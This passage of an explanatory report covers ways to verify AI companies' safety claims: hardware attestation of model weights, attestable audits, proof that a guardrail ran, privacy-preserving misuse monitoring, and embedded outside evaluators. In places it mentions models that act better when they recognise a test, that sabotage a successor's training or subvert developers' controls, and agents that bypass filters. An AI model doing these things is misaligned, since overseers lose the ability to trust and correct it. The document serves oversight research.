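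Receipts would still be useful in a dispute, because a provider could not easily deny having sent a response it had signed. A receipt is stronger evidence if it is signed by a TEE that has measured its weights, because the customer can then link the response to the attested machine, and through it to the committed model. Guan has built a prototype and tested it on a simulated chain of services.

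## Whether verification can reach safety commitments

AI companies make promises about safety as well as privacy. They say that they tested a model before releasing it, that filters block dangerous requests, or that they will slow down if the risks grow. Some of these promises are about what a computer does, such as running a particular filter, and a TEE can sign a statement about that. Others are about what managers decide, and auditors can't use hardware to check whether those decisions were good.

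### What a machine can attest

| Safety commitment | What a machine could attest | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model in use is the one the company evaluated | The weights that produced an answer match the evaluated weights | Whether new instructions or tools have changed how the model behaves |
| The model got a stated result on a stated test | This test code ran on these weights and questions and gave this result | Whether the test measures the danger |
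| A filter or monitor checks each request | A particular program processed a particular request and response | How often the program is wrong |
| The company will use good judgment, for example by delaying a risky release | At most, some of the test results that the managers saw | Whether the managers acted on them, and whether they were right |

A commitment to the weights, combined with a TEE or a proof of the computation, already covers most of the first row.

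A customer who wants privacy can check the machine that receives their own prompts. Safety filters are harder to verify because they exist mainly to stop other people, such as those asking for help with a weapon, and these people have no reason to check that the filter is on. An attestation for one customer's answer does not show that the provider filters everyone's requests, or that it has no unfiltered copy of the model elsewhere. To establish that, an auditor would need evidence about every machine that runs the model.

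Many safety claims are also too vague to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing how to audit AI companies before there is much to audit. Companies rarely make standardized claims about risk that evidence could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

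### How an attestable audit works

An outside test of a closed model involves two secrets. The provider does not want to give an auditor its weights, and the auditor does not want to give the provider the test questions, because the provider could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both sides send their secrets to a TEE that runs the test and reveals only the result. The procedure has six steps:

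1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. A TEE starts from a public software image, creates an encryption key and attests to both. The provider and the auditor check this evidence.
3. The provider encrypts its model and sends it to the TEE. The auditor does the same with the code and questions.
4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops malicious code in the test or the model from interfering with the rest of the system. The test produces a single overall result.
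5. The TEE signs a statement that ties this result to hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a transparency log.
6. When the provider later offers the model to customers, it loads the weights into a TEE, which refuses to run them unless their hash matches the one in the log.

With each answer, the customer receives a second signed statement, which covers:

Hash(M) ‖ p ‖ x ‖ R

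Here M is the model, *p* the prompt, *x* the answer and R the test result. A customer who gets a dangerous answer could use this statement to show a regulator that the audit had missed something. The system would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without a GPU. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversations, with 500 prompts for each. The enclave had little memory, so they compressed the model to 4-bit precision.

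| | Enclave | Ordinary CPU server, same number of cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

According to the paper's introduction, inference in the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. But the detailed prices show that 21.7 is the ratio between the ordinary CPU server and the GPU. The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU, at $5.80 compared with $0.12.

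Most of that gap comes from running a language model on a CPU, which nobody would do for a large service. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on confidential GPUs to have an overhead as low as five times. That estimate now looks cautious, since Yin and Wang measured losses of 1% to 28% running models on a single Blackwell GPU in confidential mode. Blackwell servers can also protect several GPUs together, which removes a hardware limit that Schnabl and colleagues listed in 2025. An audit is also much less work than serving customers, so a provider could tolerate a high overhead per token.

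The design has an optional step for models that are too big for the TEE. The provider loads the full model, the TEE compresses it and signs a statement linking the two versions, and the auditor tests the compressed one. The provider can then deploy the full model and cite the compressed model's audit. In the prototype, the 4-bit and 16-bit models gave toxic answers at similar rates but differed by more than seven points on general knowledge. A dangerous ability could also differ between versions, so this step seems risky for a safety test.

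The toxicity rate of the same compressed model varied from 1.7% to 2.4% between runs. Schnabl and colleagues attribute such small differences to randomness in how the model selects words. A provider could gain a little by repeating the audit and publishing only its best score, so the auditor should insist that the log record every run.

All parties have to trust the hardware vendor, which for the prototype is Amazon. They could repeat the audit on TEEs from several vendors, so that a regulator could choose which vendor to trust. But each additional TEE would hold a copy of the weights and questions, and a flaw in any one TEE could expose both.

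*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes other research on similar evidence in the form of "model property cards", signed records of how a model performed or how fairly it treated different groups. It cites *Pal\*M* (2026), which applies the idea to large generative models.

### Proving that a filter ran

Jin and colleagues study cases where the developer of an AI agent, such as a chatbot that gives financial news, claims that a well-known safety filter checks the agent's answers in everyday use. Users cannot see whether the filter is running, and the developer does not want to publish the agent's instructions.

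The system puts the filter in a public wrapper program inside a TEE. The TEE measures the wrapper and then loads the private agent, and everything that enters or leaves the agent must pass through the filter. For each answer, the TEE can sign a statement containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and the answer. A user compares the measurement with the published code and recalculates the hash, without learning anything about the agent's instructions.

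In simulated attacks, the check caught every alteration to the filter, attestation or answer. Running inside the TEE added 34% to response times on average, and signing a statement took about a tenth of a second. The TEE server cost about 18 times as much as the smallest ordinary server that could run the agent, but still only 19 cents an hour.

One weakness of the experiment is that the filter's model, Llama Guard 3, ran outside the TEE, and the wrapper called it through OpenRouter. The signed statement shows that the wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter for checking, but users have to trust the services along that route to run the real Llama Guard. Running the filter's model in a TEE with a measured copy of its weights would remove the need for that trust, at a higher cost.

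The private agent is also a risk because the TEE does not measure it. If the agent could run commands in the enclave, it might bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text instructions, not executable code.

### Whether an attested safeguard makes a model safer

The main objection is that an attestation shows which code ran, but that code may do little good. Llama Guard, for example, caught 54% of the unsafe examples in a set of real conversations, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. A user could verify that the filter had checked an answer, and the answer could still be unsafe. The filter's code is also public, so a dishonest developer can search for harmful answers that pass. Jin and colleagues accept this objection and warn developers not to advertise their system as proof of safety.

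Attested test results have the same limitation. If a company trained its model to do well on a safety benchmark, a TEE would still sign the inflated score. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether this has happened with the alignment benchmarks that companies report. An attestable audit keeps its questions secret, which helps against training on those questions but not much against a model that can recognize a test and behaves better than usual during it.

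Attestation can show that the safeguard in use is the one people have reviewed. Without it, a company could show researchers an excellent filter and then run a cheaper one, or switch it off when traffic is heavy. Attestation therefore lets customers use the error rates researchers measured to help judge the service they are using. Jin and colleagues hope that the research community will agree on which open-source filters count as best practice, so that ordinary users need only check that an agent runs one of them.

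This reply seems right for specific promises. If a company says it runs a named filter on each answer, hardware can support that claim, and anyone can separately study how good the filter is. The objection is much stronger against a claim that a model is safe, because nobody knows which tests or filters would be enough to establish that.

If a company kept its filter secret and had an auditor review it privately, customers could still verify that the reviewed filter was running, but they would have to trust the auditor's judgment that it worked well.

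### Looking for misuse in data that the customer holds

OpenAI and Anthropic both want to monitor how businesses use their most capable models, and many of those businesses do not want either company to hold their prompts. Each company has designed a system in which the data stays under the customer's control and software searches it for misuse.

OpenAI's system is called Private Safety Processing. Under ZDR, the prompts and responses stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In both cases, automated systems look for patterns across related requests and raise an alert when they find one. OpenAI learns the alert's category and severity, and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can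 share the underlying content with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards stores the data in the customer's own account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, work on biological weapons or stolen credentials. Anthropic sends the alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer therefore has to find people to handle the alerts.

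| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
| Who controls the keys | The customer | The customer, if it turns this option on |
| Who investigates an alert | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider learns from an alert | Its category and severity | Not specified in the announcement |
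| Review by the provider's staff | None, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse and content the customer shares | None required |

Accounts differ on how long Anthropic's customers must keep the data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the 30-day rule will still apply, while The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies. A customer should settle this in writing before relying on either account.

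Customers could verify some of this themselves. If the data is stored in their own cloud account, they can see where it is, who has permission to read it and when Anthropic's software opened it. They can also withdraw the encryption key. But the software has to decrypt the prompts to search them, and the customer's logs do not show what it does with them afterwards. A customer of either company would have to trust that the software sends out only what the company describes.

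If the detection software ran in a TEE, a customer could check its measurement before releasing the key, and a reviewer could confirm that the program sends out only a category and a severity. Neither company's announcement mentions attestation. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its Private Inference service relies on TEE hardware. Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the summary of a talk by the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to data. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

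Updates could be especially difficult because misuse detection has to change quickly when attackers find a new trick, and each change produces a new measurement that somebody has to review. Reviewers would also need to see the detection rules, but neither company has disclosed its criteria for deciding that something is unsafe.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers OpenAI's design entirely workable, but he told CBINEWS that the hard part is verifying it (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026).

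### Whether monitoring needs stored data

Anthropic defended its 30-day rule in an August risk report quoted by Axios, calling retention "essential" for detecting and preventing attacks that spread over many sessions and accounts.

OpenAI agrees about the danger. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave Axios and other reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either question alone could come from an honest engineer. OpenAI says software can detect the combination while the content remains under the customer's control.

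The two companies disagree less about whether to keep data than about who should keep it. Gogia said a system cannot detect behavior over time unless it keeps some record. In August, he described Anthropic as wanting enough content to investigate a case itself, and OpenAI as leaving the case with the customer and keeping only the alert. Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position by agreeing to let customers hold the data, which weakens the argument that the provider must store it.

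A provider might still do better with its own copy in two situations. An attacker might use stolen accounts at several companies, and software that examined each company's data separately would detect only part of the attack. The provider would have to combine some information across customers, and neither announcement explains how. The customer could also be the attacker and ignore every alert. A provider that sees only an alert's category and severity would have little evidence to challenge an innocent explanation. Both schemes are for business customers, who are easier to identify than anonymous users, so the risk is probably smaller than it would be for the general public.

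### What resident evaluators can examine

The commitments that hardware cannot verify are mostly about how a company behaves. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check whether the company followed its safety practices and report incidents. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes him comparing these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise.

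Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the finished model is not enough. A model could cause harm inside the company long before its release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alerts. An attestation could show that a monitor was running, but not that anyone read its alerts.

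METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has six employees in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). One of METR's first projects was estimating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

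They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A TEE could have certified the benchmark scores, but people would still have had to interview the researchers and weigh the other explanations. Verifying a promise to slow down would require the same kind of evidence, because someone has to judge how fast the company is moving and why.

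OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, testing and internal use.
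- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), including failures that the company's own monitors missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one unreleased model, and read their unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many records of earlier training and test runs, and OpenAI's written arguments that a model is safe. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve each evaluator.

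This is less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the original pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organizations but agrees the program falls short. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work for OpenAI than an independent assessment. That seems fair given who will use its findings.

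### What the evaluators can publish

Outsiders depend on what evaluators are allowed to tell them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to study that material and share their conclusions.

Published assessments can leave out much of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.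 METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

OpenAI's evaluators work under similar limits. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that are only used internally. The second restriction is serious, since Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise inside the company before a model is released.

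Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation an "attestation", but it is a statement by the company, unrelated to hardware attestation. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can also disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so readers would at least know where to be suspicious.

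Gyges argues that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic, because it has too few people, it has close social ties to AI companies' staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. An accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, apart from free use of the models, and its openness about the redactions is some evidence of independence. But the point about authority is hard to answer, because both AI companies invited their evaluators voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

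Under Transluce's agreement, its complete, unredacted report will go to one body with some power over OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access directly to the committee.
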